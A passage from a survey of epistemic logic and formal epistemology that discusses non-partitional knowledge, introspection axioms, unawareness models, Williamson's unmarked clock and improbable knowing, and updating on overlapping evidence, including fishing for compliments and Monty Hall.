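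An agent can remember things in order and still lack positive introspection. In the earlier example with P(a) = P(c) = {a, b, c} and P(b) = {b, c}, the only fact to remember is "not a". It is true at both b and c, but the agent remembers it only at b. The distinction matters in practice. Geanakoplos shows that finer information can leave an agent worse off on average unless truth, positive introspection and nestedness all hold.

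### Why negative introspection is the axiom to drop

The agent's evidence explains why truth and positive introspection hold in most of these examples. Suppose the agent recognises each proposition on some list whenever it is true, and let P(w) be the set of states at which every proposition it recognises at w is true. Then w belongs to P(w), so truth holds. If w′ is also in P(w), those propositions are true at w′, so the agent recognises them there too, possibly along with others. P(w′) is therefore a subset of P(w), which is positive introspection. But the agent need not recognise when a proposition on the list is false, so negative introspection can fail.

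Any P that satisfies truth and positive introspection arises in this way, since one can use the possibility sets themselves as the list of facts. The agent in the overlap example does not fit the description, because "not a" is true at both b and c but the agent recognises it only at c.

Samet describes the same agents by comparing what they would know at different states. If truth and positive introspection hold, the agent considers w′ possible at w exactly when it would know at w′ everything that it knows at w. If negative introspection also holds, it considers possible only states at which it would know exactly the same things. Without negative introspection, the agent can therefore consider possible a state at which it would know more than it does.

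Proofs are the clearest example of evidence that people can recognise when it is there but not when it is missing. A mathematician who has searched all day without finding a proof cannot tell whether none exists or the search was too short. Shin suggested that when an agent's knowledge comes from logical deduction, we should require it to satisfy only truth and positive introspection.

Shin and Williamson later made the point exact for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited time and memory. As Bacharach and Mongin (1994) summarise the result in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, the machine starts from some facts and a theory of arithmetic, and it knows what it can derive from them by a mechanical procedure. The logic of this knowledge is S4, and negative introspection cannot hold. A consistent machine of this kind never proves that 0 = 1. If it had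 negative introspection, it would know that it cannot prove this, and so would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

The argument for partitions in the previous section requires an agent to rule out every state at which it would have had different information. To do this, the machine would have to survey everything it will ever prove and notice what is missing, which it cannot do however careful it is.

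However, possibility sets don't represent proof-based knowledge well. If a statement of arithmetic is true in state a and false in state b, one of the two states is mathematically impossible. If we leave out the impossible state, the agent automatically knows whether the statement is true, because it knows whatever is true at every state. Geanakoplos's example works only if we allow states that the agent cannot yet refute, even if a better mathematician could.

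### Samet's complexity argument

Samet reaches the same conclusion from the limited capacity of the mind. He works with propositions instead of events, and his agents need not know all the logical consequences of what they know. He assigns each proposition a degree of complexity, with no upper limit on how complex a proposition can be, and makes three assumptions:

- "I know φ" is at least as complex as φ.
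- "Not φ" is at least as complex as φ.
- "I know that I know φ" is exactly as complex as "I know φ".

He then supposes that at each state the agent cannot know any proposition above some level of complexity. If that level is 10, the agent does not know a proposition φ with complexity 11. To form the proposition "I do not know φ", we add "I know" and then "not" to φ. Neither addition makes it simpler, so the result has a complexity of at least 11, and the agent cannot know it either. Negative introspection therefore fails for every proposition above the limit.

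Positive introspection only concerns propositions that the agent already knows. Suppose the agent knows φ and "I know φ" also has a complexity of 10 or less. By the third assumption, "I know that I know φ" is no more complex than "I know φ", and neither is any longer chain of the same kind. An agent can therefore satisfy positive introspection completely, as long as "I know φ" stays within the limit for every φ it knows.

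Because the third assumption might seem to favour positive introspection unfairly, Samet also considers a matching assumption for negative introspection, that "I know that I do not know φ" is no more complex than "I do not know φ". This does not change the result, because "I do not know φ" was already too complex for the agent.

The argument shows that negative introspection is demanding because it requires an agent to keep track of everything that is not in its mind, whereas positive introspection requires it to keep track only of what is. But we cannot apply the argument directly to an agent described by a possibility function, because such an agent knows every logical truth, however long, and so exceeds any limit on complexity whether or not it has negative introspection. Samet's argument therefore gives us as much reason to doubt that real people's knowledge has the form that P gives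 it as to doubt negative introspection.

### When someone else draws the inference

A limited reasoner can get help from other people. In *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, Crescenzi (2023) imagines Bob, a silent-signal agent, and Carol, who reasons perfectly but has no information about the state. Bob tells Carol everything he knows. At a, he tells her that the state is a. At b, he has nothing to report, but Carol understands that he would have known {a} at a, so she infers that the state is b and tells him.

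A group's distributed knowledge is what its members could learn by pooling their information. Economists usually calculate it by taking the states that every member considers possible. At b this gives {a, b}, because Bob and Carol each consider both states possible. The calculation therefore leaves out what they would find out by talking.

Crescenzi instead models the inferences that people draw as they talk. He begins with three levels of ability: agents with both kinds of introspection, agents with only positive introspection, and agents with neither. The order in which an agent draws its inferences can affect what it concludes, so the three levels give rise to seven types of reasoner. In some groups, one member can reproduce every inference that anyone else makes, so the others can simply report to that person. In other groups nobody can, and two members have to compare conclusions after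 each has thought about the shared evidence. When everyone has a partition, the order of inferences makes no difference.

Carol contributes no evidence about the state, so Bob's problem at b must lie in his reasoning. She can help only because she knows his possibility function, which he would have needed to know to work out the answer alone. After the conversation, Bob's possibility sets form a partition. A non-partition therefore seems best understood as a description of how a person has processed some information so far, since a little conversation or reflection may change it.

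### Do people learn from silence?

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people learn too little from missing information. In an experiment published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin showed one participant, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a second participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

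In theory, a receiver should infer from silence that the number is 1. A sender with a 5 gains by revealing it, so silence means 4 or less. A sender with a 4 then gains by revealing that, and so on until only 1 is left. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3, the average of the five numbers. In practice, senders tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the hidden numbers unless they received repeated feedback.

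Benjamin Enke's 2020 study of selected information comes closer to the example of the missing gamma rays. Participants estimated an average after seeing a biased selection of signals, and a substantial share just averaged the signals they saw. Further treatments suggested that many people did not even think of the missing signals, and that the error was more common when the problem was computationally harder.

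Neither experiment measures possibility sets directly. Jin, Luca and Martin's receivers could see that the sender had said nothing, and their guesses were closely related to the beliefs they stated. The receivers may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a mistaken idea of how senders behave. Dekel and Gul would describe such people with a partition and a wrong prior, as they prefer to describe the ozone scientists. Enke's participants are better candidates for a non-partition, because many of them seem to have drawn no inference. But neither study tests whether people's possibility sets are nested or satisfy positive introspection, and the theory's predictions depend on both.

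### Unawareness

Ignoring one's own ignorance looks like a natural way to model unawareness, the state of never having thought of something. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty, which is a lack of information rather than a lack of conception. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. The buyer does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that the buyer knows that he does not know. Negative introspection must therefore fail.

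The silent-signal agent matches this description only in part. Negative introspection about {a} fails for it at b, but the event that it does not know that it does not know {a} includes both states, and the agent always knows an event that includes every state. So the scientists, who are supposed to be oblivious to the decay of the ozone layer, know that they do not know that they do not know about it.

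To avoid this oddity, Dekel and colleagues add a cat to the story of Holmes and Watson. At state a there is a human intruder and the dog barks. At b there is an intruding dog and the cat howls. At c there is no intruder and both animals are silent. Watson understands both noises but learns nothing from silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

Watson does not know {a} at b and c, and he knows this only at b. At a and c, therefore, he does not know that he does not know {a}, and he knows of this second gap only at a. Further steps alternate between {b, c} and {a, c} forever. At c, Watson has no knowledge about {a} at any level, so it seems fair to call him unaware of the human intruder.

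But c is the only state at which he is unaware of {a}, so the event that he is unaware of {a} is {c}. Watson never knows {c}, and he always knows that he does not know it, so by the same test he is aware of {c}. At c, he has never thought of a human intruder, yet he is aware of the event that he is unaware of one. A person might know that there are things they have not thought of, but they should not be able to name one.

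### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues prove that no possibility function can avoid this problem. They write U(E) for the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E. They do not define U in terms of knowledge, but ask only that it satisfy three axioms:

- **Plausibility:** if the agent is unaware of E, it does not know E and does not know that it does not know E. So U(E) lies inside both not-K(E) and not-K(not-K(E)).
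- **KU introspection:** the agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. So K(U(E)) is empty.
- **AU introspection:** if the agent is unaware of E, it is also unaware of being unaware of E. So U(E) lies inside U(U(E)).

The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose that the agent is unaware of E at some state. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of U(E). By Plausibility, it does not know that it does not know U(E):

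U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ not-K(not-K(U(E))).

By KU introspection, the agent never knows U(E), so not-K(U(E)) is the set of all states, Ω. The agent therefore fails to know Ω wherever it is unaware of E. But P(w) always lies inside Ω, so an agent with a possibility function knows Ω everywhere. Therefore U(E) is empty, and the agent is aware of every event. Watson satisfies the first two axioms and violates the third.

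One could keep the set of states but give up the possibility function, by allowing a knowledge operator K that does not come from any P. The agent might then fail to know Ω. This helps very little if the agent still knows whatever follows from what it knows. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing, and being unaware of a single event would leave it with no knowledge.

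If we give up that assumption as well, the three axioms become compatible with some unawareness. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the agent at c knows that the state is a or c, but does not know that it is a, b or c. They reject this solution too, because someone who is aware of a proposition should at least know that it implies itself. In a standard model this implication is true at every state, so an agent who is aware of anything knows Ω. An agent who is unaware of one event would then have to be unaware of every event and know nothing.

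Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, reaches a different conclusion. An unaware agent's knowledge does not satisfy the rule that agents always know Ω, so Rathke argues that this rule cannot be used to refute the standard model, and he proposes a revised rule and a more general K. This might allow a set of states to represent unawareness, but possibility functions still cannot, because they always obey the original rule. The conditions in Fukuda's theorem do not refer to unawareness, but in a finite model where every state has positive probability, they also rule out an agent that overlooks its own ignorance.

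### Giving unaware agents simpler states

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the theorist's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If a person has never thought of city regulations, his descriptions should not mention them, so a proposition about the regulations should be neither true nor false in the states he considers possible.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops this idea for several agents. Its model has many sets of states, some more detailed than others, which form a lattice. Schipper illustrates it with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that there may be a lawsuit, which would reduce their value by $20, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would increase it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit, and each knows what the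 other has overlooked.

The most detailed set has four states, which specify both whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation. A simpler set has two states that describe only the lawsuit, and another has two that describe only the innovation. The simplest set has a single state that describes neither. At each of the four detailed states, the owner considers possible both of the states that describe only the lawsuit, so he is uncertain about the lawsuit and unaware of the innovation. At both of those lawsuit states, the buyer considers possible only the state that describes neither, so the owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit.

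The impossibility proof fails in this model because "not" works differently. The event "no innovation" contains only states that mention the innovation and in which it does not occur. States that do not mention it belong neither to the event nor to its negation. The owner never knows that he is unaware of the innovation, so the event "the owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" contains every state that mentions the innovation. He does not know this event, because the states he considers possible do not mention the innovation. The proof requires that he know it automatically.

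These agents reason perfectly about the possibilities they can conceive. *Interactive Unawareness* deliberately keeps strong properties of knowledge, and *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) explains why. If an agent satisfies truth and positive introspection, economists can study how unawareness affects its behaviour without confusing those effects with the effects of faulty reasoning. This approach separates unawareness from faulty reasoning, which the early literature on non-partitions tended to conflate. Watson makes a mistake in reasoning when he fails to think about silence, whereas the owner makes no mistake with the concepts he has.

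Fagin and Halpern had earlier kept ordinary possibility sets and added a list of the sentences that the agent is aware of at each state. The agent explicitly knows something only if its possibility set supports it and the sentence is on the list. This approach is flexible enough to represent people who are bad at logic as well as people who lack concepts. If the possibility set supports a sentence that is not on the list, the agent knows it only implicitly, and Schipper finds such knowledge hard to interpret. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it.

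### Do the axioms ask too much?

Other critics reject one of the theorem's axioms. Fritz and Lederman argue in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) that there are three notions of awareness, and that ordinary sets of states may well be adequate for two of them. In their model, each state comes with a grouping of all the states, and the agent is aware of an event if it splits no group. The firm's owner would group together states that differ only in whether there is an innovation. He is therefore aware of the lawsuit, which splits none of his groups, but unaware of the innovation, which splits them.

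This violates Plausibility. Suppose the owner has no information, so he considers all four detailed states possible. He never knows that there is an innovation, so Ω is the event that he does not know this, and he knows Ω. He therefore counts as knowing that he does not know about something he has never thought of.

Whether that is absurd depends on what it takes to know an event. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, distinguishes events from the sentences that express them. "It is raining or it is not raining" expresses Ω, and so does "every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium", a theorem of game theory. Someone can know Ω through the first sentence without understanding the second. Similarly, the owner can know Ω without thinking about innovations. The impossibility proof relies on Plausibility at this point, since the event that the unaware agent must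 fail to know is Ω.

Holliday has another reason to weaken Plausibility. Modica and Rustichini, two economists who worked on unawareness before the theorem, defined an agent as unaware of E if it neither knows E nor knows that it does not know E. An investor might be sure he knows that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and hiding the losses through fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know. By their definition he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has thought about it. He may instead be unaware of the sophisticated kind of fraud that deceived him.

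Holliday therefore represents awareness separately from knowledge. His states can be partial. One state might specify Ann's move in a game but not Bob's, while more detailed states specify both. At each state, one function gives the possibilities the agent's knowledge does not exclude, and another gives the possibilities the agent can entertain. To be aware of an event, the agent must be able to imagine filling in each possibility it can entertain so that the event occurs, and also so that it does not. Events still obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", some of which fail in the lattice model.

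This also helps with Dekel and Gul's question about the sense in which the ozone scientists consider state a possible. Holliday objects to reading a possibility set as a list of what the agent considers possible, because a state belongs to the set if nothing the agent knows rules it out, whether or not the agent has ever thought of it. On this reading, P(b) = {a, b} means only that the scientists' knowledge does not rule out a decaying ozone layer, and we would need the second function to represent whether they had ever thought of that possibility.

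## The case that ideally rational agents can lack a partition

The ozone scientists could have inferred from the missing gamma rays that the ozone layer was intact, but they never thought to. Evidence externalists hold that an agent can lack a partition even after drawing every conclusion it can. Gallow defines externalism as the view that someone can have a certain body of total evidence without having the evidence that it is their total evidence. Internalists deny that this can happen to a rational person.

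Many of the arguments for externalism come from Timothy Williamson, who identifies a person's evidence with what they know. On his view, the agent's probabilities come from conditioning a prior on P(w). His agents are logically perfect and understand their situation, including the function P. They can still fail to know which possibility set they have, because their eyesight is limited or a trick of the light may have fooled them. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), he adds that ordinary people, who reason less well, are no better placed, since "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight".

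### The red wall

Suppose an agent looks at a wall that is either red and normally lit (state a) or white and lit by a red lamp (state b). At a, the agent sees that the wall is red and so knows it. At b, the agent doesn't know that the wall is red, because it isn't, but it cannot rule out a, because nothing looks wrong. So P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}, as in the silent-signal example. Positive introspection holds, while axiom B and negative introspection fail at b.

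The agent at b cannot infer that the wall is white from its own ignorance because, like the silent-signal agent, it does not know that it is ignorant. But Watson could have noticed the dog's silence, whereas a person fooled by a lamp has nothing similar to notice.

In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow turns the example into a general argument. Almost every source of information sometimes produces a falsehood without warning, and a falsehood cannot be evidence. If such sources never supply evidence, even when they work, we have hardly any evidence. But if they do supply it when they work, a person whose source has just failed lacks a piece of evidence and has no reason to think it is missing.

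An internalist can reply that the agent has the same evidence in both states, namely that the wall looks red. Its possibility set is then {a, b} in both, which gives a partition. But this reply risks scepticism. Williamson considers a model in which each state combines how things are with how they look, and any appearance can go with any reality. If the agent knows only about appearances, it knows nothing about the outside world except what is true in every state. The internalist can soften this by saying that the wall's appearance makes it very probable that the wall is red, but nobody could become certain of a wall's colour by looking at it, however good the light.

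Some everyday cases seem to support the externalist without relying on worries about scepticism. Suppose you are waiting in a café for a school friend you haven't seen for years. You might mistake a stranger for her, but when she walks in you recognise her at once. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow adapts this case from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and thinks it is persuasive only because you cannot be sure beforehand that you will recognise your friend. She might look only vaguely familiar, as a stranger might, and you would then know that your evidence leaves open whether it is her. If you were sure that you would recognise her, a vaguely familiar face would show that someone else had walked in, so you would still know what your evidence is.

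### The unmarked clock

Williamson's other main example is a case against positive introspection. You glance at a distant clock that has one hand and no markings, and you can tell roughly where the hand is pointing. Gallow sets out three claims about this case that cannot all be true:

- **Inexactness:** the strongest thing you learn is that the hand lies somewhere from x to y, with both endpoints included.
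- **Margin for error:** you know that if the hand is exactly at y, then you do not know that it is no further round than y.
- **Positive introspection:** if you know something, you know that you know it.

By Inexactness, you know that the hand is no further than y. By Positive introspection, you know that you know this. But Margin for error implies that you could not know it if the hand were at y, and you know this implication too. You can therefore deduce that the hand is not at y. This contradicts Inexactness, because the strongest thing you learned was compatible with the hand being at y.

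The margin-for-error claim is plausible because a hand at y looks almost the same as a hand just past y. If the hand was exactly at y and you believed that it was no further than y, you would be right only by luck. Gallow points out that leaving out the endpoints does not avoid the contradiction, which returns if you know that you could not know the hand had not reached y when it was only a tiny distance short of y. Williamson concludes that we should reject positive introspection.

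A finite clock illustrates his alternative. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, uses a clock with twelve positions, and the agent can locate the hand to within one position. So P(i) = {i−1, i, i+1}, counting 12 and 1 as neighbours.

Suppose the hand is at 2, and let E be P(2), the event {1, 2, 3}. The agent knows E at 2. At every other position, its possibility set includes a position outside E, so K(E) = {2}. Each possibility set contains three positions, so none fits inside {2}, and K(K(E)) is empty. At 2, the agent knows E but does not know that it knows E. If the agent initially gave all twelve positions equal probability, it now gives probability 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3. It knows E only if the hand is at 2, so the probability on its evidence that it knows E is 1/3. By symmetry, the same is true of P(i) at every position i.

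The truth axiom holds on this clock, since each position belongs to its own possibility set. Axiom B also holds, because if the agent considers j possible at i, it considers i possible at j. Both introspection axioms fail. In the wall example, by contrast, positive introspection holds and axiom B fails.

### Improbable knowing

The probability that the agent knows E can be much lower than 1/3. If the agent has to allow for h positions on each side, its possibility set has 2h + 1 members, and the probability is 1/(2h + 1). On a clock with very many positions and a margin of 50, this is 1/101. The agent also knows that the probability is no higher than this, because at every position its possibility set has 101 members, and it knows E at only one position.

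Williamson lets the margin for error vary to show that this can happen even if the agent does not know its own margin exactly. A larger margin makes the agent's knowledge of the hand's position less precise. Let q be the probability that the margin equals its actual value, and suppose that larger and smaller margins are equally likely. If the margin is larger, the agent cannot know E. If it is the same, the probability that the agent knows E is below 1/2, as before. If it is smaller, the agent might always know E. The total probability that the agent knows E is therefore at most q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. So the agent can know E even though, on its evidence, it is no more likely than not that it does.

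Williamson calls this improbable knowing, and he accepts it mainly because stricter standards for knowledge do not remove it. They widen the margin, which lowers the probability further. The problem disappears only when the margin covers the whole dial and the agent learns nothing by looking.

Williamson also accepts the consequences for action. Suppose it is rational for Hamlet to do something if and only if he knows a certain fact. He knows it, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he does not. Williamson holds that it is still rational for Hamlet to act. If Hamlet holds back, his misleading evidence gives him a good excuse but not a justification. Williamson sees no reason to expect a theory of knowledge to keep rational people out of such predicaments.

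Improbable knowing also offers an answer to an old puzzle. A historian has carefully checked each of 500 claims in her book and knows each one is true. If she deduces that all 500 are true, we hesitate to say she knows this too, because even careful historians make mistakes. Williamson suggests that she does know it, even though it is improbable on her evidence that she does. In one of his models, we can set the probability that she knows any particular claim at 99%, independently of the others, so the probability that she knows all 500 is below 1%. He thinks we mistake this low probability for a lack of knowledge.

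### Taking a peer seriously

In *Evidence*, Dorst gives an argument that does not depend on eyesight or on the claim that evidence is knowledge. In the example, you and your colleague Disa are looking at two spoons, and you know that you both have the same evidence about which is longer. You are 70% confident that it is the top one, and the evidence does in fact support that level of confidence. Then you learn that Disa is less confident.

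If you were certain that your evidence supported 70% confidence, you would also be certain that it supported 70% for Disa, who has the same evidence. Since she has no other information about the spoons, her lower confidence would show only that she had misjudged the evidence. You should then not change your own confidence about the spoons. But Dorst thinks that you should become at least a little less confident. If so, you cannot have been certain what your evidence supported, even though you had judged it correctly.

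Some philosophers would accept that someone who has judged the evidence correctly may ignore a peer who hasn't. Even if Dorst is right, his conclusion is not quite that P fails to be a partition. Greco's *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* distinguishes uncertainty about which evidence you have from uncertainty about what that evidence supports. The unmarked clock involves the first kind of uncertainty, but you and Disa may know exactly what your evidence is.

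An example in Dorst's *Higher-Order Evidence* shows the difference. You hear an argument that a universal basic income is affordable, and it is either good (g) or bad (b). Good arguments tend to look good, but bad ones often survive in public debate because they look good too. So Dorst supposes that you should be 80% confident that the argument is good if it is good, and 40% confident if it is bad. You should leave both possibilities open in either state, so your possibility set is always {g, b}. This is a partition with one cell, but you cannot tell whether you should be 80% or 40% confident. With a prior of 2/3 for g, your later probabilities average to your prior, so Self-Evidence is the only one of Fukuda's three conditions that fails.

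Uncertainty about your own rational probabilities requires a non-partition only if those probabilities come from conditioning a known prior on P(w). Economists usually assume that they do, and so does Williamson. Without that assumption, Dorst's argument shows that a rational agent may be unsure what to think, but not whether the agent's possibility sets overlap.

### Around the hand or around the guess

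Salow and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker keep positive introspection by rejecting the margin-for-error claim. Following Stalnaker, Salow proposes that your evidence depends on your best guess about the hand rather than on where it actually is. If your best guess is 21 and you are never off by more than 2, you know that the hand is no further than 23, even if it is at 23. Hammond treats the coffee drinker the same way, with an impression of sweetness in place of a guess. Salow's proposal gives a partition if you can always tell what your best guess is.

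*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* argues that Williamson's clock misrepresents measurement. With the hand at 23 and a margin of 2, the agent in his model considers 21 to 25 possible. But a person who measured the hand's position as 21 should consider 19 to 23 possible. If you measured it as 21 and had also heard that the hand was at either 20 or 23, you would probably think it was at 20, so you could hardly know that it was between 21 and 25. On this objection, the model fits only people whose measurements are always exactly right and who don't realise it.

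Williamson's richer model allows for mistaken appearances. A state includes both the hand's real position and its apparent position, and the agent always knows the apparent one. If the two differ by d, the agent knows only that the real position is within h + d of the apparent one, or within h when they match. Positive introspection still fails, because the agent knows where the hand appears to be but not how accurate that appearance is.

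Recent defenders of positive introspection, including Stalnaker and Greco, can explain the same facts in terms of what is normal. On a simple version of this approach, an error of up to h is normal, and the agent knows the same things in all normal states with the same appearance. If the error d is larger than h, the agent knows the position only to within d. The table compares the two rules when h = 1 and the hand appears to be at 21.

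| Real position | Possible positions if errors add to the margin | Possible positions if small errors are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 to 22 | 20 to 22 |
| 22 | 19 to 23 | 20 to 22 |
| 23 | 18 to 24 | 19 to 23 |
| 24 | 17 to 25 | 18 to 24 |

When the hand is at 21, the agent knows under both rules that the hand is between 20 and 22, and it considers 22 possible. If errors add to the margin, the agent would not know this at 22, so at 21 it does not know that it knows it. If small errors are normal, the agent would have the same knowledge at 22, and positive introspection holds. Negative introspection still fails, because when the hand is at 24 the agent considers 21 possible, and at 21 it would know more. The normality rule therefore gives an S4 agent with nested possibility sets, which makes the unmarked clock much more like the red wall.

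The two rules disagree about a hand at 22 that appears to be at 21. The agent correctly believes that the hand is between 20 and 22, but the belief would have been false if the hand had been one step further on. Williamson denies that this is knowledge because the belief is too close to error. Someone who explains knowledge in terms of what is normal can say that nothing unusual has happened and that the agent does know. The clock example alone does not show which view is right. Salow calls his own best-guess account a promissory note because he does not answer others' criticisms of it.

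### "p, but my evidence does not support p"

Another objection is that externalism makes absurd states of mind rational. One such state is epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while also believing that one shouldn't. On Dorst's twelve-position clock, suppose again that the hand is at 2. The agent considers 1, 2 and 3 possible, so it is 2/3 confident that the hand is at an odd number. But at both 1 and 3 it would consider two even numbers and one odd number possible, and should be only 1/3 confident of "odd". At 2 it is therefore 2/3 confident of the claim "the hand is at an odd number, but my evidence does not support being 2/3 confident of that". At every position on the dial, the evidence favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even, so the agent is certain that its evidence does this.

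The red wall case raises a milder version of the problem. Salow supposes that, under the lamp, the agent's evidence makes it 90% likely that the wall is red. The agent also knows that if the wall is red, its evidence makes that certain. It should therefore be 90% confident that the wall is red, even though its estimate of the confidence its evidence supports is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99, or 99%.

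In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Dorst (2018) replies that some mismatch of this kind can be rational. In the basic-income example, if the argument is good, you should be 80% confident that it is. But you also leave open that you should be only 40% confident, so your estimate of the right level of confidence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. This gap looks like ordinary self-doubt, which would be forbidden altogether by any rule requiring your confidence always to match your estimate. Dorst proposes a principle, Trust, that allows some uncertainty about what one's evidence supports but rules out the clock's possibility sets.

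Williamson accepts that his agents' evidence can strongly support odd claims. On the clock with a margin of 50, the probability of "the hand is in this range, but I don't know that it is" is 100/101. He agrees that nobody could be justified in believing a claim of the form "it's raining and I don't know that it's raining". He concludes that a high probability short of certainty is not enough to justify a belief.

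Other replies concern the meaning of "evidence". Greco suggests that a person can have a piece of evidence for one task but not for another. For example, what you see might let you put your finger on the clock's hand without letting you say where it points. If we specified the task, we would no longer need to say that people are uncertain of their own evidence. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow rejects negative introspection because of the red wall but tries to avoid akrasia. He suggests that once you take the possibility of a red lamp seriously, you start to use "evidence" in a stricter sense that excludes the wall's colour. Negative introspection can then fail, but never in a way that a rational person could suspect in their own case.

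### Certainty and the inner world

This dispute is partly about what evidence entitles a person to. Gallow uses "evidence" for what a person may be certain of, and warns that others use the word differently. On his reading, an externalist has to say that at 2 the agent may be certain of E while thinking it probably shouldn't be. If a person can know something while having some doubt about it, it isn't very odd for them to know it without knowing that they know it. But an agent that conditions on E gives it a probability of 1, so anyone who uses P for updating needs Gallow's stronger reading. One could therefore accept what Williamson says about knowledge in the clock case and still deny that his agent should condition on everything it knows.

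The other part is about whether we know our own minds better than the world around us. Littlejohn and Dutant describe internalists as holding that two thinkers have the same evidence if they are in the same mental states, not counting states such as knowing, which depend on the facts. This view differs from Gallow's internalism. It does not by itself guarantee a partition, because you might confuse neighbouring appearances of the clock, just as the coffee drinker might confuse neighbouring impressions.

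Williamson argues that hardly any mental state is luminous, where a state is luminous if you are in a position to know you are in it whenever you are. Suppose you feel cold at dawn and warm by noon, but warm up so slowly that you cannot tell one moment from the next. If feeling cold were luminous, you would know that you felt cold whenever you did. But on Williamson's account you cannot know this unless you also feel cold a moment later, since otherwise you would have come too close to being wrong. It would follow that you still felt cold at noon. The argument uses the same margin for error idea as the clock example. Weatherson argues that Williamson misinterprets the requirement that knowledge be safe from error. *Anti-luminosity* also rejects the argument about feeling cold, but offers a separate counterexample to positive introspection for knowledge.

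Salow thinks best guesses may escape this problem, because a guess has to take one definite value, whereas a feeling of cold can fade by imperceptible steps. Williamson doubts that looking inward helps much, writing that the "inner world is not much easier to know than the outer". He finds it at least as hard to read the time from the clock's appearance in his mind as from the clock itself.

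## How to update when possible pieces of evidence overlap

An agent that updates at face value conditions its prior on its evidence, P(w), without considering what it can infer from having received that evidence rather than some other. There is nothing more to infer if the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, but there often is if they overlap. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must take this extra information into account.

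### A rise the agent can foresee

Suppose the three states in the overlap example are equally likely. At a and b the agent learns "not c", which leaves a and b with probability 1/2 each. At c it learns "not a", which leaves b and c with probability 1/2 each. The probability of b therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever state is true.

The agent's later probabilities no longer average to its prior, so it violates the reflection principle. The average for a is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which matches the prior. But the average for b is 1/2, which is too high, and the average for c is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which is too low.

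Gallow points out that an agent that foresees this has no reason to wait, since it knows that it will soon have more evidence and will give b a probability of 1/2. But if it raises b to 1/2 now and splits the rest evenly between a and c, either piece of evidence will then raise b to 2/3. If it moves to 2/3 in advance, the evidence will raise b to 4/5, and so on. The process stops only when the agent is certain of b before learning anything.

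One reply draws on work by the philosopher Adam Elga. The agent now knows that its later opinion will be the rational response to its evidence, but it won't know this later, because it will be unsure what its evidence is. So it should defer to the opinion its later self would have if told which evidence it has. The later self would give b a probability of 1/2 if told that its evidence is "not c", and zero if told that it is "not a". These average to 1/3, as they should. Gallow doesn't think this removes the problem. The later agent can reason that 1/2 is the right probability for b on either piece of evidence, so not knowing which one it has seems irrelevant to b.

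### Fishing for compliments

Salow uses the same structure to argue against externalism. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and you give this a probability of 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup, but never cup 2. If all you learn is that this cup is empty, face-value updating raises your probability that you are popular to 1/2.

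You can then repeat this, and each round doubles the odds. The probability rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and after ten rounds it is above 99.8%. You could predict this rise at the start, and it would happen even if nobody liked you.

Salow holds that intentionally biased inquiry of this kind is impossible, and concludes that we must always be able to tell from our evidence what that evidence is. Gallow agrees that no rational person could plan to do this, but he blames face-value updating rather than externalism.

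If you can see which cup your friend lifted and you account for how they chose it, you will stay at 1/3. The recipe works only if you cannot identify your evidence as yours, and an externalist might deny that anyone can produce such evidence on demand. Gallow thinks this denial would be implausible. Suppose the externalist grants that the player in the three-cups game could lack evidence about how they have updated. A trustworthy tip that the ball will stay hidden and cup 2 will stay covered then leaves only "not cup 1" and "not cup 3" as possible evidence. It is hard to see why the tip would also give the player better access to their own mind.

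The silent-signal agent has a milder bias. It cannot guarantee that its probability for a will rise, but it can expect a rise, and the probability cannot fall. Salow's full principle also rules this out, because that principle amounts to the reflection principle.

### Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is hidden behind one of three doors, a, b and c, and a contestant picks b. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors that does not hide it. The contestant learns either "not a" or "not c". If the contestant takes that evidence at face value, the probability that the car is behind b rises to 1/2, and there is no reason to switch doors.

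But suppose the host chooses at random when the car is behind b. He then has a 1/2 chance of opening c, whereas he is certain to open c if the car is behind a. Seeing him open c therefore makes a twice as likely as b, and the probability of b stays at 1/3.

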